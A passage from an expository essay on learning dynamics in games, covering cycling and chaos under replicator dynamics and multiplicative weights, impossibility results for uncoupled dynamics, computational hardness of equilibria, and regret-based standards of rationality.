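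Averaged over a full circuit, however, the players' strategies equal the equilibrium exactly. The first equation implies that ln[x/(1 − x)] changes at the rate 2(2y − 1). Since x returns to its starting value, these changes cancel out, so y averages 0.5. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), which studies a related model of ethics in medicine, uses the same argument. The players' average payoffs are also zero, as at the equilibrium.

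Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved a similar result for a broad family of gradual learning rules in zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium. From almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began infinitely often, even if the players use different rules from the family. But random shocks can disrupt these regular cycles. When Engel and Piliouras (2023) added shocks to replicator dynamics in *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games*, the players in matching pennies ended up spending almost all their time close to pure heads or pure tails, however small the shocks were.

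### Why fixed steps spiral outwards

Computer programs usually learn in separate steps. Multiplicative weights is the step-by-step version of replicator dynamics: after each round, a player multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η × payoff), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The step size η determines how strongly the player reacts. For the matcher,

new x = x exp[η(2y − 1)] / { x exp[η(2y − 1)] + (1 − x) exp[η(1 − 2y)] }

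From x = 0.5 and y = 0.7, a step with η = 0.1 raises x to 0.52 and leaves y unchanged. H falls from 0.0525 to about 0.0524, so the players have moved slightly away from the equilibrium.

This happens at every step. If we plot the players' log-odds, ln[x/(1 − x)] and ln[y/(1 − y)], the paths of replicator dynamics are closed convex curves. A step of multiplicative weights moves along a tangent to the curve, so it always ends outside. Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but do not stop it. Near the equilibrium, the distance grows by about 37 per cent per circuit if η is 0.1 and by about 3 per cent if η is 0.01.

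Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that play also moves towards the boundary, where at least one action has almost no probability, in any zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium. Their result covers players with different step sizes and some step sizes that decrease over time. Cheung, in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, independently found the same movement for fixed step sizes. He also proved that if the equilibrium is unique and the step sizes are small enough, at least two of the probabilities keep falling almost to zero and recovering for ever.

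A small change to the rule reverses the spiral. Optimistic multiplicative weights replaces the latest payoff u(t) in the exponent with 2u(t) − u(t − 1), which amounts to assuming that the latest change in payoffs will repeat. A matcher therefore adjusts sooner when the opponent begins to show fewer heads. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that in zero-sum games the players' current strategies, not just their averages, then converge to equilibrium. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) gives another rule with this property for games with a unique equilibrium.

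In matching pennies with η = 0.1, two optimistic players who are already near the equilibrium get about 27 per cent closer with each circuit. If only one of them is optimistic, their distance from it stays almost constant. So a player cannot bring play to an equilibrium just by choosing a better rule for itself. Bailey and Piliouras conclude that equilibrium predicts play, even in zero-sum games, only if agents use rules carefully designed to reach it. That may overstate how special the rules must be, since following a trend is an ordinary way to forecast.

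### Chaos

Two numbers describe the players' strategies in matching pennies, so learning in continuous time cannot be chaotic, because a chaotic path through two dimensions would have to cross itself. Rock-paper-scissors needs four numbers, two for each player, so this argument does not rule out chaos there. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) simulates replicator dynamics in a zero-sum version of the game where a draw gives one player a small gain and the other an equal loss.

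In the simulations, every path was regular when the reward for a draw was zero. When the reward was 0.25, some paths became chaotic, which means that tiny differences between two starting points grew exponentially. In one series of runs, the first player began by playing rock with probability 0.5 and paper with a probability between 0.01 and 0.05. Play was chaotic when the probability of paper started at 0.03 or less, and regular when it started at 0.04 or more. In the most chaotic of these runs, a small difference grew by a factor of 2.7 about every 20 units of time.

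The players' average payoffs still equal the equilibrium payoffs. Sato and colleagues add that a risk-averse player would prefer the equilibrium, because payoffs on a chaotic path vary more. This is true if the payoffs are amounts of money, but von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities already reflect the player's attitude to risk, so only their average matters.

Chaos is probably not limited to one game. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied games with random payoffs and many possible actions. The range of conditions under which learning settled at a single point shrank to nothing as the number of players grew.

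Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, constructed a game in which replicator dynamics can carry out any computation, with the starting strategies as the input. No general method can determine whether play in this game will ever enter a given region of the strategy space, because such a method could also determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which is impossible.

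Andrade and colleagues conclude that it is also undecidable in general whether play gets close to an equilibrium, because this is a special case of the same question. This conclusion needs a further argument, since a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable. Their construction may need as many as 10^17 actions, although they think the true number is smaller. For multiplicative weights, they proved only that the algorithm can simulate computations of limited length. The theorem therefore rules out a general method of prediction, but small games may still be easy to predict.

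### Unreachable and unstable equilibria

An equilibrium is unreachable under a learning rule if players who start elsewhere do not approach it, and unstable if players who start very close to it may move far away. Under replicator dynamics, the equilibrium of matching pennies is unreachable but stable, because players who start near it stay near it. Under multiplicative weights with a fixed step size, it is both unreachable and unstable. The difference matters to someone who could place the players at an equilibrium, perhaps by publishing a recommendation. Small errors would do little harm under replicator dynamics, but under multiplicative weights they would eventually lead the players far from the equilibrium.

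Learning is most reliable in potential games. In these games, a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. Players who take turns to improve their payoffs therefore raise the potential with every change, and if the number of actions is finite, they must eventually stop at an equilibrium. The prisoner's dilemma is an example, with a potential of 0 if both players cooperate, 2 if one defects and 3 if both do. Learning leads straight to mutual defection, an equilibrium that is easy to reach but worse for both players than mutual cooperation.

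Even a potential game can have equilibria that learners move away from. Suppose two colleagues each choose between old and new software, and both earn 1 if they both choose the new software and nothing otherwise. Both choosing the old software is an equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone. But if each chooses the new software with some positive probability, it has the higher expected payoff for both. Under replicator dynamics, that probability then rises towards 1. Leaving the old equilibrium can take a long time. If each starts with a probability of 0.01 for the new software, reaching 0.5 takes about 103 units of time, and from 0.001 it takes about 1,005.

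Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, found equilibria of this kind in some standard examples of congestion games, in which the cost of a road or machine depends on how many players use it. Theorists use these examples to show how much worse an equilibrium can be than the best possible outcome. For one class of games, the total cost at an equilibrium can be up to 2.5 times the lowest possible total. In a three-player example that reaches this ratio, the bad equilibrium is the worst point of the potential, and it repels all players who start with a positive probability for every action.

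These equilibria depend on exact indifference. If the colleagues also earned 0.1 each when both used the old software, that equilibrium would attract them whenever both gave the new software a probability below 1/11. Piliouras and colleagues accept that an equilibrium normally attracts learners if every player would lose by deviating from it. They argue that after a small change to their examples, the bad equilibrium would attract learners from only a tiny region of starting points. This is a good reason not to forecast the worst equilibrium in those games, but in the prisoner's dilemma, learners can be drawn to mutual defection from any starting point.

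Mixed equilibria are generally unstable in potential games. The two drivers have a mixed equilibrium in which each keeps right with probability 0.5. If both become slightly more likely to keep right, each does better by keeping right more often, and they soon settle on that side.

### Whether a good average is enough

In a zero-sum game, there is a strong case for judging players by their averages. The learner in matching pennies earns what it would have earned at the equilibrium, and a designer who wants an equilibrium strategy can use the recorded average. With multiplicative weights, how close the average comes to equilibrium depends on the step size. Cheung notes that players who know they will play T rounds can choose a step that brings their averages within order 1/√T of equilibrium. For a fixed step, the usual proof guarantees only that the error eventually becomes roughly proportional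 to the step.

Outside zero-sum games, the players' separate frequencies of play can converge to an equilibrium even though the players earn much less than they would in that equilibrium. Suppose the drivers Ann and Bob use fictitious play. Ann begins as if she had seen Bob keep right slightly more often than left, and Bob begins as if he had seen Ann keep left slightly more often than right. Ann therefore keeps right, Bob keeps left, and they crash. This reverses both forecasts, so in the next round Ann keeps left, Bob keeps right, and they crash again. They continue to switch sides and crash, so each keeps right half the time. Their frequencies converge to the mixed equilibrium, in which they would earn 0.5 each on average, but they earn nothing in every round.

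The averages are misleading because they leave out which actions the players take at the same time. A little randomness and forgetfulness would help Ann and Bob. Foster and Young show in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* that fictitious play can fail in some coordination games, whereas players who eventually forget the past and sometimes act at random coordinate in the long run.

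In Shapley's game, even the players' average strategies may fail to converge to an equilibrium. *On Learning Algorithms for Nash Equilibria* reports that under multiplicative weights the players' cumulative distributions drift away from the equilibrium in a variety of settings. Piliouras and colleagues, by contrast, describe a game with six players and two actions each. If the players start with suitably symmetric strategies, each player's average strategy converges to a Nash equilibrium and their joint play approaches a correlated equilibrium, while their current strategies remain chaotic. Slightly asymmetric starts lead to various cycles instead.

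Cycling can also leave everyone worse off. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* contrasts the harmless chaos of zero-sum games with a model in which learners who want to avoid congestion do worse than at equilibrium, even on average. For example, many commuters might choose between two identical roads, where the delay on each is s^p and s is the share of traffic using it. An even split gives everyone a delay of (1/2)^p. If everyone reacts strongly to yesterday's delays, all the traffic may switch from one road to the other each day, giving everyone a delay of 1, which is 2^p times as long, or 16 times if p is 4. Piliouras and colleagues prove that ordinary learning rules can produce losses on this scale. Small enough learning steps prevent these losses but also make the commuters slow to respond to real delays.

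### Whether cycling players are irrational

Human players also cycle in experiments. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, observed persistent cycles in a laboratory population of randomly matched players. In *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, fixed pairs played three-action games of the kind Shapley studied. Their average play was close to equilibrium, although the data contained strong cycles. Equilibrium was therefore a poor predictor of the next move in these experiments, even though it predicted average play well.

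Players in a regular cycle are also missing an opportunity. Suppose a bystander bets at even odds on the opponent's coin in matching pennies, always choosing the likelier side, and her bets do not affect the players. On the path that starts at x = 0.5 and y = 0.7, she wins about 0.26 per bet on average, while the matcher wins nothing on average. The matcher has the same information but adjusts too slowly to use it. But if he switched to her strategy, the opponent would learn from different behaviour, and the cycle would change.

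Sato and colleagues argue more generally that any opponent who can extrapolate even crudely can exploit learning that follows a regular path, so regular cycles are a sign that the learning rule is too simple. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach a Nash equilibrium or become chaotic, since neither leaves an opponent anything to exploit. But a player choosing a best response only needs to forecast the next round, and chaos mainly spoils forecasts of the distant future. In the paper's own example, forecast errors grow slowly enough that an opponent who knew the learner's current strategy could still profit from it, so chaotic play is not as safe as equilibrium play.

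A player who cycles can therefore be criticised for its forecasts, but not for trying to raise its payoff. Missing the equilibrium does not show that a player has done badly either, since both players in Shapley's game earn more by cycling than they would at equilibrium. According to *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026), the known proofs of convergence mostly cover special classes, such as potential games, two-player zero-sum games and two-player games in which one player has only two actions. These proofs therefore give limited support to the reply, often made by defenders of equilibrium, that players will get there eventually. A rule that moves straight towards an equilibrium would always reach it, but the players would have to compute the equilibrium before taking the first step.

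## Whether any learning rule can always reach Nash equilibrium

To compute an equilibrium in advance, players need to know everyone's payoffs and have enough computing power. Most research on whether a learning rule can always reach equilibrium is therefore about what a rule can achieve with less information or less computing power. Other results concern the geometry of the equilibria, which can obstruct learning even when both are unlimited.

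### Payoffs that the other players cannot see

Players can usually observe each other's actions more easily than each other's payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning dynamic uncoupled if the way a player changes her strategy can depend on her own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Fictitious play and replicator dynamics are uncoupled, but moving straight to an equilibrium is not, because which strategies form an equilibrium depends on everyone's payoffs.

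Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled dynamic reaches Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. Their theorem covers dynamics that run in continuous time, change smoothly and without randomness, and depend only on the players' current strategies. It also assumes that a successful dynamic would make small deviations from equilibrium shrink exponentially.

One of their proofs uses a three-player game that the economist James Jordan introduced in 1993. Ann, Bob and Carol each show heads or tails. Ann wants to differ from Bob, Bob from Carol, and Carol from Ann. Each earns 1 for differing and 0 for matching. With only two sides to choose from, somebody always matches the person they want to differ from, so the only equilibrium is for each of them to show heads with probability 0.5.

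Now suppose that Carol earns a instead of 1 when she shows heads and Ann shows tails. If Ann shows heads with probability x, heads is worth a(1 − x) to Carol and tails is worth x. Carol will mix only if these are equal, so in equilibrium

x = a / (1 + a)

If a is 1.1, for example, Ann has to show heads with probability 0.524. Her equilibrium strategy depends on a number that appears only in Carol's payoffs, which an uncoupled rule cannot use.

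To see why this makes the rule fail, suppose all the payoffs are 1 again, and that Ann shows heads with probability 0.51 while Bob and Carol show heads with probability 0.5. If a were 0.51/0.49, or about 1.04, this would be the equilibrium, and a successful rule would have to keep Ann at 0.51. Ann's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule has to keep her at 0.51 in the original game too, although her equilibrium probability there is 0.5. The same argument applies to Bob and Carol, so no player corrects their own error when the other two are at 0.5.

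The rest of the proof uses a matrix that describes how fast each player's probability changes in response to each small deviation from the equilibrium. Its diagonal entries describe how players respond to their own deviations, and they are all zero. The eigenvalues of the matrix are the growth rates of small deviations, and their sum equals the sum of the diagonal, which is zero. If every deviation shrank, the eigenvalues would all have negative real parts and could not add up to zero, so at least one deviation does not shrink. Under replicator dynamics, for example, Ann, Bob and Carol end each circuit near the equilibrium about 38 times as far from it as they began.

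Indifferent players at a mixed equilibrium have no reason to correct themselves, but learning can also fail when each player has a definite best response. Hart and Mas-Colell give another example, in which two players each choose a point on a disc. When they are near the centre, each wants to be in the same direction as the other but twice as far out. The only equilibrium is for both to choose the centre, and a player who left it while the other stayed would do worse. Yet if both start slightly off centre, each moves towards a point further out than the other's.

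The failure comes from a lack of information rather than from a particular idea of rationality, because Hart and Mas-Colell do not assume that the players try to raise their payoffs. They contrast this with Aumann and Brandenburger's simplest result, in which rational players who know their own payoffs and each other's strategies must be in equilibrium. An uncoupled rule uses exactly this information, but the information is not enough to guide players to an equilibrium when they start elsewhere. Players know more in special classes of games. In a zero-sum game, for example, a player can infer her opponent's payoffs from her own, and some uncoupled rules do converge.

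### Random search with a little memory

Players who can choose at random might simply search until they find an equilibrium. The difficulty is that no player can recognise one alone, because each can check only whether her own action is a best response. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, found that success depends on how much the players remember:

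| What each player can use | What an uncoupled rule can guarantee |
|---|---|
| The last round | Not even that play reaches a pure equilibrium whenever one exists |
| The last two rounds | Play reaches a pure equilibrium whenever one exists |
| A longer but fixed number of rounds | Long-run frequencies approach an approximate equilibrium, but the probabilities used in each round may not |
| A finite memory that can hold any information | The probabilities used in each round also approach an approximate equilibrium |

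A pure equilibrium is one in which nobody randomises. The rule that finds one with two rounds of memory is simple:

- If everyone took the same actions in the last two rounds, and yours is a best response to the others', repeat it.
- Otherwise, choose among all your actions with equal probability.

Once the players have taken the actions of a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they all repeat them forever. If they repeat any other combination, at least one of them is not playing a best response, so she randomises and eventually breaks the pattern. When they have not just repeated a combination, everyone randomises, so there is always some chance that they will play an equilibrium twice in a row, and eventually they do.

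With only one round of memory, a player whose action is a best response has to repeat it, because the current combination might be the only equilibrium, depending on payoffs she cannot see. In some games, this stops the players from ever making the moves that would lead to the real equilibrium. With two rounds, everyone can keep moving until a repetition occurs, and then test it. (One round is enough for two players who always have a unique best response.)

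The search can take a long time. Suppose ten players have two actions each and there is one pure equilibrium. Random play reaches it with probability 1/1,024 in any round, so the players need about a million rounds on average to reach it twice in a row.

For reaching mixed equilibria, a memory that holds only a fixed number of recent rounds is less useful than one in which a player can choose what to store. The players may by chance repeat the same actions in all the remembered rounds, and those rounds would then look the same in two games that require a player to use different probabilities. A player who can choose what to store can record the probabilities it found and that the search is over, and use those probabilities from then on.

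Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, studied a rule with only one round of memory, in which each player either switches to a best response or, with some probability, repeats her last action. Repeating lets one player move while another stays put, which never happened with the two drivers, who kept switching sides together. Johnston and colleagues proved that the rule reaches a pure equilibrium in all but a small fraction of games that have one, provided that no player is indifferent between her actions and there are many players compared with the number of actions. That fraction falls exponentially as players are added.

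The result counts every possible ranking of outcomes equally, but the games people play are not a random sample. It also excludes games such as matching pennies, which have no pure equilibrium, and gives no limit on how long the players will take to reach equilibrium.

### Rules that follow a trend

Players can also use memory without searching at random. In the rules that Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call higher-order, each player keeps extra variables as well as a current strategy. One such variable, z, follows the player's payoffs p with a short delay:

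dz/dt = λ(p − z)

The player then responds to p + γλ(p − z) instead of p. When payoffs are rising, z lags behind them, so the extra term is positive. The sum is roughly a forecast of the payoffs γ units of time ahead (γ is not a discount factor here). This rule is the continuous-time version of the optimistic rule that converges in zero-sum games.

In the game of Ann, Bob and Carol, replicator dynamics with γ = 2 and λ = 10 spiral inwards, and each circuit near the equilibrium brings the players about 56 times closer to it. The rule is still uncoupled, since each player uses only her own payoffs. The theorem of 2003 does not cover it because every extra variable adds −λ to the diagonal of the matrix, so the growth rates no longer have to add up to zero. With γ = 0.5, the players do not look far enough ahead and still spiral outwards.

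Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, proved that if a finite game has an isolated equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, and the equilibrium meets a mild regularity condition, then some higher-order rule leads to it from nearby starting points. But the right rule depends on the game. For example, tripling the payoffs of Ann, Bob and Carol makes the rule with γ = 2 unstable again. A player who knew her own payoff function could correct for this by rescaling. They also proved a more general limit that is harder to avoid. For some pairs of games that differ in who interacts with whom, no higher-order rule of this kind is stable at the mixed equilibria of both.

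Some equilibria are also poor targets, such as the two drivers' mixed equilibrium, in which they crash half the time. In gradient play, players adjust their strategies in the direction that raises their payoffs. The 2023 paper shows that a higher-order version of this rule can converge to an equilibrium like the drivers' only if its extra variables are unstable by themselves. Toonsi and Shamma call rules like this "unsuitable, if not irrational" as models of learning. They propose that a learner's strategy should at least approach a best response when its payoffs stop changing, and link this requirement to the stability of the extra variables. A rule designed to reach every equilibrium may therefore do badly in an unchanging environment, where maximising expected payoff is straightforward.

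### Equilibria that form a loop

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, removed the limits on information. Their rules may use everyone's payoffs and unlimited computing power, but must be continuous, must not randomise, and may depend only on the players' current strategies. The main example is a game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published in 1986:

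| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

These six pairs of actions are equilibria: (Top, Left), (Top, Right), (Middle, Right), (Middle, Centre), (Bottom, Centre) and (Bottom, Left). Only one player changes action between each pair and the next, and that player is indifferent between the two actions, so all the mixtures in between are equilibria too. The same is true between the last pair and the first, so the equilibria form a closed loop of six edges.

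The set of all pairs of mixed strategies, by contrast, is a solid block without holes, so it contains a disc whose rim is the loop. If a rule brought all starting points to the loop in a uniform way, it would eventually carry the whole disc into a thin tube around the loop. The rim would still go once around the tube. But the rim of a disc that lies inside a tube can't go around the tube unless the disc tears, and a continuous rule can't tear it. Some starting points must therefore stay away from the loop.

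Milionis and colleagues conclude that there are games in which all such rules fail to converge to equilibrium. This claim is stronger than what they prove, because they define convergence strictly. They call a point chain recurrent if the players can return to it with arbitrarily small nudges, and they count a rule as converging only if its chain recurrent points are exactly the Nash equilibria.

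Biggar and colleagues point out that a rule can fail this test and still take the players to an equilibrium every time. In the game above, a rule could lead everyone straight to Top and Left, where both players earn 1, the most either can earn. This rule fails the test because players would not stay at the other equilibria. If the rule instead made players stop at any equilibrium they reached, small nudges could move them around the loop, and the rule would bring them back through strategies that are not equilibria, so they could keep circling forever. The theorem is therefore a warning about small errors, but it does not show that players can't reach an equilibrium.

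The example also depends on ties. Biggar and colleagues emphasise that almost all games are non-degenerate, which roughly means that they have no such ties, and that convergent rules exist for all of these games. One rule moves players towards a single chosen equilibrium. Another divides the strategies into regions, each with its own equilibrium, and blends the directions of movement near the borders. For the two drivers, this second rule could lead pairs who lean right to keep right, pairs who lean left to keep left, and pairs exactly on the border to reach the mixed equilibrium.

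Milionis and colleagues also extend their theorem to approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than ε by deviating. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the approximate equilibria of the example form a thick ring, whose hole stays open at least until ε reaches 0.09. Small changes to the payoffs do not close the hole, so the result holds for a set of games with positive volume, including non-degenerate ones. However, the result again requires the chain recurrent points to fill the whole ring, which a player content with any approximate equilibrium does not need.

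Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, found a similar barrier in games with continuous choices. They studied local equilibria, where neither player's payoff is rising in any direction that player could move. Designers of learning systems often settle for a local equilibrium when a full equilibrium is hard to find or does not exist. In the paper's example, two players with opposed interests each choose three numbers between 0 and 1, and the payoff is a quadratic function of all six. The local equilibria form a six-edged loop and one isolated point. No continuous learning rule without randomness can leave all of these points fixed and also bring every starting point uniformly close to the set. The same barrier applies to sets of approximate local equilibria in nearby quadratic games.

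The barrier applies to gradient, optimistic and momentum methods, and to methods whose step sizes change over time. A method can avoid it by randomising, making discontinuous jumps, moving along the set of equilibria, or aiming for a selected equilibrium rather than treating all of them alike. Memory helps only if it changes the shape of the target, for example by filling the hole with additional memory states. It may therefore still be possible to find one local equilibrium, but we should not expect a general proof that an ordinary gradient method is stable at all of them.

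### The work of computing a single step

The learning rules that converge in non-degenerate games require the players to find an equilibrium before they start, and computer scientists have strong evidence that finding one is hard.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some program solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, and they call the class of such problems P. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, for the same reason as in this typical example. A very large number of points are joined into lines, and a short program gives the neighbours of any point. Given one end of a line, the task is to find another end, which must exist because a finite line with one end has a second. But if each point's label has 100 binary digits, the line may have up to 2^100 points, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

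Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two players, which means that the problem is in the class PPAD and that a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every other problem in the class. Most experts believe that no such method exists (that is, that P and PPAD are different), but nobody has proved this.

Although finding an equilibrium is hard, a learning rule might still reach one through steps that are each easy to compute, even if the players need an astronomical number of them. Biggar and colleagues call a rule locally tractable if each step is easy. Their Impossibility Conjecture is that if a locally tractable rule converged to equilibrium in every game, P would equal PPAD.

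Two special cases have been proved. If a rule always moves straight towards an equilibrium, one step reveals a line on which the equilibrium lies. Finding an equilibrium on a given line is tractable, so a locally tractable rule of this kind would make finding equilibria tractable. For the rule that divides the strategies into regions, a single step from a random starting point would almost certainly reveal whether the game has more than one equilibrium. That problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check, so a randomised program could then solve all such problems quickly.

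A third result concerns rules that come with a measure of progress, which changes in the same direction at every step until the players reach an equilibrium. The potential in a potential game is an example. Finding such a measure is a standard way to prove that a rule converges. If both the rule and its measure were easy to compute, finding an equilibrium would be a form of local search, which improves a score until no further improvement is possible. PPAD would then equal a smaller class called CLS, which experts also think unlikely.

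The general conjecture may be hard to prove. Biggar and colleagues describe a contest in which a prover tries to find an equilibrium by asking an adversary where a supposedly convergent rule goes from various points. The adversary answers with tiny steps of a familiar dynamic, which the prover could have calculated alone. If P and PPAD are different, in some games the adversary can still produce a convergent rule that matches all those answers, so the answers have not helped the prover. Proving the conjecture would probably require examining how a rule computes its steps. Biggar and colleagues left the conjecture open in February 2026, and a November 2026 paper by Soleymani and colleagues that discusses their work does not mention a proof or a refutation.

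Random search avoids this difficulty as well as the others. In Hart and Mas-Colell's procedures, each player only has to check her own best response and perhaps choose at random, which is easy. But the procedures are impractical because they may need so many rounds.

### Whether an unreachable equilibrium can be a standard

Milionis and colleagues write that "Nash equilibria are not enough" to describe how play develops, and Biggar and colleagues think economists should consider alternatives. Concluding that equilibrium is not the standard of rational play would go further than either claim.

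These theorems concern rules that have to work in every game, so people can still reach equilibrium in the games they actually face, as drivers in most countries do by keeping to the same side of the road. An ideal can also be useful even if nobody can reach it. Perfect play exists in chess, and although nobody can compute it, a commentator can still call a move a mistake because it turns a theoretical win into a draw.

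However, the comparison with chess is too favourable to equilibrium. A perfect chess strategy guarantees its result against any opponent, whereas outside zero-sum games an equilibrium strategy may be a good choice only if the other players play their equilibrium strategies too. A defender of equilibrium therefore needs a reason to expect them to do so. The theorems weaken the usual reason, which is that players will eventually learn to.

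The rules that do succeed also require players to act in ways that are hard to describe as maximising. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the rule with two rounds of memory makes both players cooperate half the time until they defect together twice. The method does not work without such experiments. Hart and Mas-Colell note that even forbidding players to choose the action that is currently worst for them can prevent convergence. In the game of Ann, Bob and Carol, each player has only two actions, so avoiding the worse one means always playing a best response, which does not lead to the equilibrium.

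A player may also earn more by abandoning the rule. Suppose two people use it in chicken, where a player who dares while the other yields earns 7 and the one who yields earns 2. They will end up at one of the two pure equilibria, each equally likely, so each player expects to earn 4.5 per round in the long run. If one of them instead dares in every round, the other will sooner or later yield twice in a row, find that yielding is a best response, and yield forever, leaving the first player with 7 per round. A rule can therefore lead to equilibrium without being a best response to itself.

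So the theorems undermine the claim that learning will bring players to equilibrium in every game. They do not affect the claim that a rational player chooses a best response to her beliefs, or the theorems about what players with accurate beliefs about each other would do.

### Long-run behaviour as the meaning of a game

Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2019 that theorists should start from the behaviour of learners and ask where it leads. In Biggar and colleagues' version, the learners follow replicator dynamics. The "meaning" of a game is a function that takes any probability distribution over starting strategies and returns the probability that play ends up in each attractor. An attractor is a set of strategies that draws in all play that starts near it.

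Take the game in which Ann and Bob each earn 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing otherwise. If x and y are their probabilities of choosing High, the boundary between the starting points that lead to High and those that lead to Low is the curve

x² + xy + y² − 2(x + y) + 1 = 0

If all starting points are equally likely, learners reach High about 74 per cent of the time and Low about 26 per cent. The game has three Nash equilibria, including a mixed one, but the definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't specify how likely each is. The proposal rightly gives the mixed equilibrium a probability of zero, since almost no learners would reach it.

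Predicting play by its attractors is less informative in matching pennies. Replicator dynamics circle the equilibrium there, and small nudges can move the players from any circle to any other. The only attractor is therefore the whole set of strategies, so the prediction rules out no strategy. Nash equilibrium at least predicts the players' average behaviour correctly.

The results also depend on the choice of replicator dynamics. In matching pennies, multiplicative weights with a fixed step size and its optimistic version produce different long-run behaviour. The meaning of a game would therefore depend on how its players learn. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict what particular learners will do, but then the theorist has to show that the players learn in that way. We also don't yet know whether attractors are generally easier to compute than equilibria. Biggar and colleagues conjecture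 that a fast algorithm can find attractors, but have not proved it.

A more basic problem with the proposal as a standard of rationality is that knowing where replicator dynamics lead doesn't settle whether players should learn that way. In the prisoner's dilemma, the dynamics lead to mutual defection from almost every starting point. But a learner who could do better with another rule would have no reason to accept that outcome as rational just because most learners of one kind end up there.

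Another option is to keep learning uncoupled and aim for a less demanding outcome. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that some uncoupled rules lead to correlated equilibria in every game, although uncoupled rules cannot guarantee Nash equilibrium, which seems to require less coordination. They suggest, not quite seriously, a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which there must be some coordination either in the equilibrium or in the way players learn. Players who see each other's past actions can coordinate through this shared history, without a mediator or knowledge of one another's payoffs.

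## Low regret as a substitute standard of rationality

The uncoupled rules that lead to correlated equilibrium work by keeping each player's regret low. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by always playing the single best action against the moves the others actually made. In 1957 James Hannan found a way for a player to make her average regret shrink to zero whatever the others do, without predicting their moves or knowing their payoffs.

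Some theorists treat low regret as a standard of rationality in its own right. An observer can check it from the record of play and the player's payoffs, without knowing what the player believed or whether the players were in equilibrium. Hart (2005) argues in *Adaptive Heuristics* that simple rules based on regret "generate rational behavior in the long run".

### External and internal regret

Write a_t for the player's action in round t, b_t for what the others did, and u for her payoff. Her external regret after T rounds is

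max over a of Σ_t [ u(a, b_t) − u(a_t, b_t) ]

Suppose the matcher in matching pennies shows heads in all 100 rounds, and her opponent shows heads in 30 of them. She earns 30 − 70 = −40. She would have earned 40 by always showing tails, so her external regret is 80. A player has "no regret" if her regret divided by the number of rounds shrinks to zero or below as the number of rounds grows.

Internal regret is about replacing one action with another. For any two actions j and k, take only the rounds in which the player chose j, and count what she would have gained by choosing k in those rounds:

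R(j, k) = Σ over rounds with a_t = j of [ u(k, b_t) − u(j, b_t) ]

Her internal regret is the largest of these numbers. Swap regret allows a different replacement for every action and adds up the gains. It is at least as large as external regret and at most the internal regret multiplied by the number of actions. So if a player's average internal regret goes to zero, her average swap and external regret do too.

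### Regret matching

One of the simplest ways to keep external regret low is regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell describe in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*. The player calculates each action's regret, which is how much more she would have earned in total by always playing that action. She then chooses among the actions with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret. If no action has positive regret, she may choose any.

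Here are four rounds of rock-paper-scissors, in which a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The last two columns list rock, paper and scissors in that order.

| Round | Player | Opponent | Payoff | Regrets so far | Next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | −1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | −1 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Rock | 1 | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
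| 4 | Paper | Scissors | −1 | 2, 3, 1 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 |

The player lost the first round with rock. Paper would have drawn and scissors would have won, so her regrets for not playing them are 1 and 2. After four rounds she has lost 2 in total. Playing paper every round would have won her 1, so her external regret is 3. Her internal regret is 2, the gain from replacing rock with scissors in round 1. Her swap regret is 5, because she could also have gained 2 by replacing scissors with paper and 1 by replacing paper with rock.

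The method works because of how it sets the probabilities. Let R_k⁺ be the regret for action k, or zero if that regret is negative. The player's own expected payoff is the average of the actions' payoffs, weighted by R_k⁺. So, provided that the opponent cannot see her choice in advance, the expected value of

Σ_k R_k⁺ × (change in the regret for k)

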